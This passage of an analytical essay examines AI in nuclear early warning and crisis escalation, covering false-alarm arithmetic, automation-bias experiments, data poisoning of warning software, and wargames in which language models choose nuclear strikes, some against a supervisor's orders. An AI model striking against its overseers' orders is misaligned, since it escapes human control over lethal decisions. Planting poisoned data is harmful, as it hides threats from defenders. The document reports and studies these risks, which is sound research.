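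Using AI to advise on an enemy's intentions is more controversial. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Peters (2026) argues that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. But he wants the Pentagon to use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Lin thinks AI is poorly suited to judging intent because there is no clear answer to test its judgements against. The disagreement matters less in peacetime, when staff can spend weeks questioning the software's output, than in a crisis, when a president may have only ten minutes to decide.

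### Two false alarms

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received signals from the country's new warning satellites. The computers indicated one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov nevertheless told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

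The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI and nuclear weapons, says there is "a very good chance" the incident could have become a full-scale nuclear war if Petrov had reported it differently. This is difficult to establish because Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the generals above him could also have waited for radar confirmation.

AI might have helped in 1983 or made things worse. A program trained on years of satellite images could have learned to recognise sunlight on clouds and raised no alarm. But the satellites were new, so few such images existed. Petrov's best argument also rested on his idea of what an attacker would be trying to achieve, which did not come from the sensor data. A program built only to recognise missile exhaust could not have taken an attacker's aims into account.

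Lin makes a similar point with an American case from November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a working warning computer, which then showed a realistic Soviet attack. He thinks an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a good training tape contains everything that a real attack would produce. His conclusion depends on where the software gets its data. The tape fed a central computer, and officers found the mistake by checking with the radar stations, whose radars had detected nothing. Software could have made the same check if it had a direct connection to each station, but not if it read only the central computer's output.

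### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further towards automatic launch than any other state is known to have gone. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes its system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Once switched on, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

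The Soviet Perimeter system automatically determined whether an attack had happened and transferred launch authority, but it left the decision to launch to an officer. It did not need AI. The officer would have known little beyond what the system showed and would have had no superior to ask. A modern version could use AI to interpret the sensor data, or could remove the officer.

There is a reasonable case for such a system. A leader who expects retaliation to follow even if the capital is destroyed has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. The rival can't expect to escape retaliation by killing the leadership, which keeps its F high. Perimeter also waited for an actual explosion rather than just a radar echo, and required a second condition before it acted. But a single bomb in Moscow, from any source, might meet both conditions by producing the explosion and cutting the link.

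Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch. This is nearly true, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite two American writers who argued in 2019 for a US version of Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz also explain why a government might want such a system. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a rival that can retaliate is usually irrational, so the rival may not believe the threat. Handing the response to a machine that does not weigh the consequences makes the threat more believable, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

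Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to test whether automating nuclear launch makes threats more credible or effective. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help Estonia, and the researchers randomly varied the kind of warning. All three experiments gave some evidence that threats backed by automated launch were more credible or more effective than other explicit nuclear threats, though Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the politicians did not. A survey can't show how a cabinet would behave under a real threat, but the results suggest that a reckless government could see some advantage in a system that a cautious one would reject as too dangerous.

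### How often an alarm would be real

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Let a be the chance of an attack in a given period, d the chance that the system detects an attack when there is one, and f the chance of an alarm when there is none. The share of alarms that are real is then

(a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-million chance in each period, and a warning system detects 99.9% of attacks but gives a false alarm in one quiet period out of 10,000. In a hundred million periods there will be about 100 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of the alarms are real. Better detection would hardly raise that share, because even perfect detection would add less than one real alarm.

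| Chance of attack in a period | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

In the second row, false alarms are a hundred times rarer, which raises the share of alarms that are real from 1% to about 50%. Even with that improvement, about half of alarms are still false. In the third row, the sensors are no better than in the first, but a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand, so about 91% of alarms are real. This share is the leader's new p. With the values used to illustrate the incentive to pre-empt, an F of 60 and an S of 100, the leader would wait in the first two rows and fire in the third. About one in eleven of those launches would respond to a false alarm.

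The 91% is also sensitive to its assumptions. If tension leads the leader to believe that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100,000, only about 9% of alarms are real. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because both sides move forces, hold exercises and jam each other's sensors. If they become ten times as common, as in the last row, the 91% falls back to 50%.

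Petrov's reasoning fits the same arithmetic. Suppose only one real attack in a thousand would begin with five or fewer missiles, while false alarms typically show only a few. A five-missile alarm would then be a thousand times weaker as evidence of an attack, and even in the crisis described in the third row, it would be real only about 1% of the time.

Independent sensors help more than any single improvement. If a satellite system and a radar system each give false alarms in one period out of 10,000, for unrelated reasons, both will give one together in only one period out of 100 million. An alarm from both would then be real about 99% of the time, even in the calm conditions of the first row. But if a common cause, such as shared software, sets off both in one period out of a million, only 50% of joint alarms would be real. An AI program that merges the two data streams could become such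 a cause, so engineers have a reason to keep the analysis of each separate.

### The case for fewer false alarms

Scharre and Depp argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and detection if armed forces use it properly. Lin thinks it could help resolve conflicting signals faster, and an accurate early warning would give leaders more time to think. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, warned against AI in nuclear weapons systems but acknowledged that it might identify threats more accurately.

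The case for using AI in nuclear warning is strongest for identifying common harmless events. Sensors have recorded sunlight, birds, satellites, space launches and missile tests for decades, and a program can learn from this data what is not an attack. There is no such record of a large nuclear attack. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warn in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that a system may therefore do well in simulations but struggle in real operations.

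It would also take a long time to confirm that the rate of false alarms was very low. If a period lasts ten minutes, one false alarm in 10,000 periods means one about every ten weeks, and one in a million means one every 19 years. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the rate was no higher than one in a million, operators would need about three million periods without a false alarm, or 57 years. They could test the software against old recordings much faster, but those tests would leave out anything that had never happened before. With ten-minute periods, the assumed chance of attack also implies a nuclear attack every 19 years on average. The record since 1945 suggests a lower figure, which would make real alarms even rarer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable, suggests that the effect of AI on stability may change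 as people gain experience with it, but warning crews get almost no experience of real nuclear attacks.

A program that suppresses false alarms may also suppress a real one. How much this matters depends on the forces the warning protects. A country with submarines at sea can miss an attack and still retaliate, so it can accept a filter that is cautious about raising an alarm. A country that relies on vulnerable missiles may insist on a sensitive system and accept the false alarms. Lin therefore argues against assessing AI in nuclear command separately from the rest of a country's nuclear posture. He points out that getting rid of silo-based missiles would reduce the danger from false warnings whatever the software, because the country would have no missiles it needed to launch quickly.

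### Whether officers would question the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer without the doubt that Petrov showed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times, and then judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an adviser offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether it was right.

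How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, then learn its limits as they know more.

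However, these percentages measure changed answers, not mistakes. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than a coin toss, and it makes sense for someone who is guessing to take advice.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of the same test, run in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had been to university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background, the estimated rates are about 8% for the cadets and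 18% for the comparison group.

The cadets appeared no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that they rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The advice was correct only about half the time, so taken literally, the figures would mean that both groups rejected nearly all the good advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that the figures can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's first answer.

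Training may explain the cadets' better result, but the study doesn't prove it because they also took the test three years later than the public, when people had more experience with AI, and were better at recognising the aircraft. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The test also measured only one kind of automation bias, accepting wrong advice. It didn't measure the failure to act when a machine gives no warning.

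Neither experiment resembles a nuclear alert, in which the stakes are far higher and the officer may have no independent way to check, but their figures can illustrate how much a human check helps. In the calm case, 1% of alarms are real. If an officer accepts every real alarm and 18% of the false ones, about 5% of the alarms passed on are real. If the officer accepts only 8% of the false ones, the share is about 11%. If the officer always agrees with the machine, the share stays at 1%.

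Improving the software may weaken this check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A crew that had seen no false alarm for 19 years would have good reason to believe the next alarm. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, but also tried less hard when the AI was confident. A warning crew that tried less hard for the same reason would provide less of a second check on the software.

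Air defence crews can trust automated systems too much or too little. In 2003 three people died in two incidents involving the US Patriot missile system. Failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed, as did a routine of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues give this as a case of too little trust, because by their account the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew overrode it. Telling officers to distrust their computers would therefore replace mistakes caused by overreliance with mistakes caused by distrust.

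### Poisoned data and intruders

An enemy may also try to sabotage the software through data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples from which a program learns so that it works normally most of the time but misreads certain inputs. Mennesson and Harjani give the example of a warning system that has learned to ignore a specific threat. Ordinary tests may miss the flaw because it appears only in the conditions the attacker chose, so it might stay hidden until a crisis. The secrecy around NC3 makes tampering harder, but it also limits who can examine the software.

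Even if a warning or communications network uses no AI, an intruder could insert false data, hide true data or delay messages. Lin (2025) writes in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that an adversary might use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems and to expose decision-makers to disinformation. A forged message that supports a false alarm could do more harm than either would alone, because a leader might take them for independent evidence. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in these networks before an intruder does.

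### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review, which Lin quotes, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions essential to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. France made its commitment in a joint paper with the other two for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, in wording close to the American text.

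China moved in the same direction in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi stressed the need for humans, not AI, to control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this "a valuable first step". No nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on human control of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so the commitments rest on the governments' own statements.

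The American and French wording covers actions that inform a decision, which on a natural reading includes assessing a warning. The 2024 statement mentions only the decision itself, so it would allow everything before that point to be fully automated. Lin thinks even the phrase "in the loop" leaves it unclear whether the loop includes early warning or recommendations about targets.

Lin shows the weakness of the phrase "human in the loop" with an extreme case, an entirely automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the president. A human technically remains in the loop because the president makes the decision, but the president knows only what the AI system has provided. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they at least raise the question of what the person is there to do. None of the commitments specifies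 how much time a leader must have to decide, what evidence must reach the leader without passing through the AI, or whether officers may refuse to pass on a warning they doubt. Petrov had separate evidence from the radars and enough freedom to report his own judgement.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) urges every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems for failures. A state could do this without waiting for an agreement, and compliance with an agreement would be hard for others to verify. For instance, it could keep raw sensor data available to its officers and regularly test them with convincing false alarms.

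## How AI could speed up or worsen a crisis

Most crises between armed states begin with a small incident, such as a collision at sea, a seized ship or shots across a border, rather than a warning of nuclear attack. They become dangerous when one side answers with more force than the other expected and the other replies in kind. How AI might affect this escalation depends on whether either side intends it.

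### Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly raises the level of violence because it expects to gain from it or fears losing otherwise. It is accidental when nobody in authority chose it, for example when a missile goes astray or software misidentifies a fishing boat as a landing craft. It is inadvertent when a leader orders an act without knowing that it crosses a line the other side has drawn. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to protect its pilots, unaware that the enemy also relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack.

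Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation call for different remedies. Threats of punishment may deter a deliberate step, but they can't prevent a software fault. After an accident, a government can apologise and offer proof that it gave no order. It can't claim this after an inadvertent step, because it did order the action. The two sides could have avoided such a step only by telling each other beforehand which targets mattered most.

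AI could worsen a crisis in several ways. A government may be more willing to use force if it can send uncrewed weapons, because none of its own people are at risk. Recognition software can misidentify a target. Planning software can list targets faster than officers can assess how the enemy regards each one, so a commander who approves the whole list may hit something the enemy considers part of its nuclear forces.

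### Faster operations and automatic replies

In October 2026 Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that AI was shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it. He also said that opaque systems were increasing the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026). CNAS (2021), an American think tank, reports that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", meaning combat too fast for people to follow. It says armed forces might then hand control to machines, and leaders could find it harder to limit or end a war.

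Faster targeting gives a president less time to think only when waiting would mean heavy losses. A navy can give diplomats a week to negotiate if it expects to lose one ship a day, but not if it expects to lose five an hour.

Automatic replies could remove the pause. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", a name that recalls stock-market crashes in which trading programs react to one another. Suppose each side's defences answer any hostile step with a slightly stronger one, starting with a radar lock and ending with a missile six steps later. If each reply takes ten seconds, the exchange reaches the missile in a minute. If an officer takes ten minutes to approve each reply, it takes an hour, which gives either government time to stop it. Each side's rule may look reasonable when its engineers test it alone. The danger comes from how the two rules interact, which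 the engineers can't test without knowing the other side's rule.

### An uncrewed boat near a disputed island

In a hypothetical case, country A sends an uncrewed patrol boat towards an island that both A and B claim. B's shore battery sinks the boat with a missile. The battery can fire with or without an officer's approval, and B's leaders don't yet know whether an officer approved this launch. A's leaders don't know whether an operator or the navigation software steered the boat into B's waters.

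Suppose a battery in state B sinks an uncrewed boat belonging to state A. The escalation is deliberate if B's government ordered the shot to drive A away, and accidental if the battery's software mistook the boat for an attacker. It is inadvertent if a B commander thought sinking an empty boat was a mild warning, but A treats the loss of any vessel as an attack. A cannot tell from the wreck which of these happened. Sending a crewed ship would have shown more clearly that A cares about the outcome, because A would have been risking sailors' lives. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, points out that people will have to deter machines, and machines will have to deter both people and each other.

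A's choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that someone in B ordered the attack. Ignoring a deliberate attack costs A an amount N, because B may try again. Retaliating for an accident costs R, because it starts a fight that neither side wanted. If the two correct choices cost nothing, retaliation looks better when q × N is greater than (1 − q) × R, or

q > R/(N + R)

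With N at 40 and R at 60, the threshold is 0.6, so a government that thinks the chances are even will wait. If a forged recording of a B officer giving the order then raises q to 0.7, A retaliates. B could release the battery's logs to show that no officer was involved, but A has reason to suspect B of forging them.

Time pressure can raise N. If A believes that B's drones will sink the rest of its patrol within the hour, N might rise to 90. The threshold then falls to 0.4, so a probability of 0.5 is enough for A to retaliate.

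The absence of a crew has the opposite effect on A. Because A has no deaths to answer for, N might be only 20, which raises the threshold to 0.75. But B had less reason to hold its fire, and A had less reason to keep the boat away from the island. Uncrewed systems could therefore cause more incidents while making each one less likely to lead to fighting. If they doubled the number of incidents and halved that likelihood, the overall risk would not change.

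### Early wargames with machines

Crises like this are rare, so researchers study them in wargames, which can reveal routes to war that planners had missed but can't show how likely those routes are. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) reported on a RAND wargame about how autonomous systems affect deterrence and escalation. They recommended assessing how new systems, and new ways of using them, could escalate a conflict, and playing further scenarios at both the operational and the strategic level. They also suggested studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets, such as the Patriot incidents of 2003.

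Later researchers had language models play the leaders. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 exercise in which a human team and an AI system each played the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. Staff members played China and responded to each council separately. The human team repeatedly raised the stakes and signalled that it would confront China, while the AI system made defensive moves aimed at keeping the confrontation limited. This was a single exercise, and the institute had doubts about the system's reliability.

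*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move game about a US–China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended on the model. How aggressively the models played also depended on whether the researchers instructed them to write out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's actions. The findings were mixed, though later papers sometimes cite them as proof that models are more aggressive than people.

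*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger simulation, in which eight fictional countries, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the model picked actions for each country from a list of 27 that ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

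All five models showed a statistically significant initial escalation. Average scores were also higher at the end than at the start, although most of those differences were not significant. In the scenario without an initial attack, 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, an average of 1.2 per simulated fortnight. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions in any scenario.

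The scoring makes the models look more warlike than their actions were. A de-escalatory action subtracts 2 points, while posturing adds 4, violence 28 and a nuclear action 60, so a country needs two de-escalatory actions to cancel one act of posturing. GPT-4 averaged 9.78 points in the neutral scenario without taking a single violent action. That scenario was not entirely neutral, because some country descriptions included an ambition to change the world order. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and they tested models from 2023. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models also produced nuclear strikes, some of them against a supervisor's orders.

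### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more advanced models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other and against themselves, over 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately picked one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

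Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Nuclear use seldom made the opponent back down. He gives the rate as 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of actions.

The share of games with actual nuclear use could be somewhat lower than the 95% figure, though still very high. Payne numbers the actions by severity and counts everything from 450 upwards as tactical use, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats against cities in which no weapon explodes. He reports that models made strategic threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

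The rules also reward escalation. The side that picks the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a big enough territorial lead wins the game. A side that makes a concession loses territory unless its rival concedes more. The number of deaths doesn't affect who wins. Some of the briefings also encourage escalation. In one scenario, each leader reads that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", which is close to an instruction to strike.

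The models behaved differently under the same rules and briefings, so those don't fully explain the results. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat in the same scenario within 16 turns.

Payne's most striking result is that GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in all of its games with a deadline but in only 17% of its open-ended games. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won 75% of the games with a deadline. Payne concludes that its apparent restraint depended on there always being another turn. He may be right, but the games with deadlines also had different stories and higher stakes, and he accepts that he can't fully separate the effects.

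Three actions in the tournament amounted to all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one of them. The other two were accidents, caused by a rule that gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of jumping one to three steps up the list. GPT-5.2 had picked a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Payne set the accident rate himself, so the ratio is not evidence of how often real accidents happen, though a forum post used it for its headline, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The two cases do illustrate how little room for error is left once a "limited" nuclear campaign is under way.

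### Whether prompts and rules drove the results

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision, in a prompt that described the scenario as an academic game. Their country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. When the two sides were evenly placed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its country was already winning, the rates were 40% and 0%. Adding an instruction to do all the reasoning in English raised the 40% rate to 93%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

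*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by specialists. The test had no points or winner, and it produced 380,560 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

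In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory let the models write their own moves in a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The countries found ways out of the crisis, even after one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear attacks.

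| Study | Task | Nuclear results | Design feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight countries, 14 days | 0–0.21% of actions for four safety-trained models, about 7% for GPT-4-Base | Countries with conflicting goals |
| Payne | Two nuclear rivals, up to 40 turns | Tactical threshold crossed in 95% of games | Escalation gains territory |
| Touchent | One decision | 0–100% of runs, depending on model, language and situation | Launching always wins |
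| Jensen and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Use in under 2% of crisis answers, threats in 8–22% | No winner or score |
| League and Dawson | Free-form moves, a few runs | No attacks until Red had a set objective | Players set their own goals at first |

The rates have different denominators, since a game contains many actions and one nuclear action is enough for the whole game to count. But the contrast remains when the task is a single decision. GPT-5.2 launched in 93–100% of Touchent's runs but chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Much of that gap comes from the design of the tests, so neither figure describes a fixed tendency of the model.

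Researchers disagree about what else affects the models' behaviour. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the training texts, because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect the objectives set by the game, but say that a few runs can't settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, as it left goals open and had no menu of actions. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying those two features separately. *The Prompt War* (2025) uses a similar method to study decisions on military intervention, giving a model the same text repeatedly with a few details changed, such as whether 65% or 25% of the public supports the operation.

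### What the simulations can show about governments

These experiments put a model in the leader's place, but governments are more likely to use one as an adviser. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would decide on a nuclear war. A cabinet might ignore a recommendation to strike, or never see it because a staff officer had already rejected it. The rates in the table are therefore not estimates of the risk of war. Estimating that risk would require experiments in which officials make the same decisions with and without AI advice. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models work together.

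The simulations are more useful for testing AI models as advisers. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once may therefore pass on advice that the model would not repeat.

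Asking a model the same question repeatedly would expose this inconsistency but not a steady bias. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which throws off every weighing by the same amount. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history like this could give confident, consistent advice that fits a past crisis better than the current one.

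A model could also distort a government's picture of its enemy. Jensen and colleagues put different countries into identical scenarios and found that models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States. They caution that some of these differences may reflect real doctrines. But if American analysts used such a model to predict North Korean behaviour, it could raise their estimate of the chance of an attack and so strengthen the case for striking first.

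The systems that armed forces use may behave differently from the models in these tests, because they have their own instructions, documents and tools. A good result on a public benchmark therefore does not guarantee that a military system will perform well. A government would have to test the complete system, in the languages its staff use and with deadlines like those of a real crisis.

### How AI could calm a crisis

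AI might calm a crisis by giving leaders better information. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), writing about conflict in space, argue that AI could strengthen deterrence by assessing threats faster and informing leaders during a crisis. In the case of the sunken boat, software that compared radar tracks with radio traffic might show within minutes that no officer had approved the shot. If that lowered A's estimate of q from 0.5 to 0.2, A would have little reason to retaliate, even under time pressure. Good information makes fighting over a misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't always favour restraint, because it can also reveal that an attack was deliberate.

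Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If a government has an hour to respond and its staff need 40 minutes to work out what happened, its leaders have 20 minutes to deliberate. Software that did the same work in 10 minutes would give them 50. They would lose this advantage if commanders used the saved half-hour to strike sooner, or if a rival's faster forces shortened the hour. Leaders can limit the first problem, for instance by requiring a minimum delay before retaliating for the loss of an uncrewed vehicle, but they can do much less on their own about the speed of a rival's forces.

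Uncrewed systems make that kind of delay easier to accept. A government that has lost a boat can demand compensation, publish the evidence or sink a similar boat in return, without having to justify its restraint to bereaved families. Replacing crewed patrols with uncrewed ones would therefore lower the risk in places where ships already meet every day. The benefit is more doubtful where a government would never have sent a crew, because the machines create encounters that would not otherwise happen.

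Some scholars expect people to keep control in any case. CSIS stresses that human decisions remain central in a crisis, and Burgess Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, complains that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on the debate about military AI. James Johnson, by contrast, argues that decision-support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. His objection is strongest where software makes the judgement itself, and weaker where it only finds facts sooner or helps leaders question a plan they already favour.

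AI could also directly help de-escalate a crisis. Staff could ask a model how a rival might misread a planned statement, or have it draft ways for both sides to back down without humiliation. Panda and Reddie suggest that models could similarly help human players in wargames think through an adversary's likely responses. They also urge strategists to write more about ending wars and tolerating defeat, partly so that future models learn from it.

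How a staff questions a model may matter in a crisis. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and 28 of 72 other answers. Most of the 40 alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one included a nuclear element. Eight of the alternatives were clearly more restrained or cooperative than the same models' usual answers, and four were more forceful. A staff that asks a model only to choose among prepared military options would not see such proposals.

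## Arms racing and military imbalance

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours, who may then arm too. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies.

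### The security dilemma and software

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. To judge the advantage, he asked how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If this amount, k, is more than one dollar, attack has the advantage, and if it is less, defence does.

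Suppose a state buys $100 million of new forces and its rival can't tell what they are for. If each state responds by spending half of what the other just spent (k = 0.5), the rival spends $50 million to restore its safety, the first state answers with $25 million, and the purchases keep shrinking as total spending approaches $200 million. If k is 1.2, the replies are $120 million, then $144 million, and they keep growing until one state runs out of money. But if the rival can buy something that is clearly useless for attack, such as fixed fortifications, the first state has no reason to respond and the race stops after one round.

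Governments act on their estimates of k, which can be badly wrong. In 1914 most European leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, so they hurried to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

AI may worsen the dilemma because much of a weapon's capability lies in its software. The same recognition program can steer an interceptor into an incoming drone or a drone into a power station, and nobody can tell from a photograph which job an aircraft is programmed to do. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable measurement exists for AI, and that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.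 An update could also improve a whole fleet of drones overnight, with no new factory for a satellite to photograph, so a cautious planner will tend to assume that the rival already has the better version.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that limits on numbers of weapons do not suit AI, because states are competing over computing power, chip plants and talent. Chips and chip plants are physical, so a rival can estimate roughly how much AI a country could run, but it will know much less about how good the software is.

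### Whether AI favours attack

The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI, which summarises governments' views, includes the suggestion that AI could shift the balance from defensive to offensive action. This is hard to test in general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people variously use "balance" to mean the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage or the difficulty of the task, and suggests that an overall verdict is unlikely to be very useful.

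*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines, one form of conflict at a time, what happens when both sides invest more. This approach suits AI because software makes it cheap to multiply searches or weapons.

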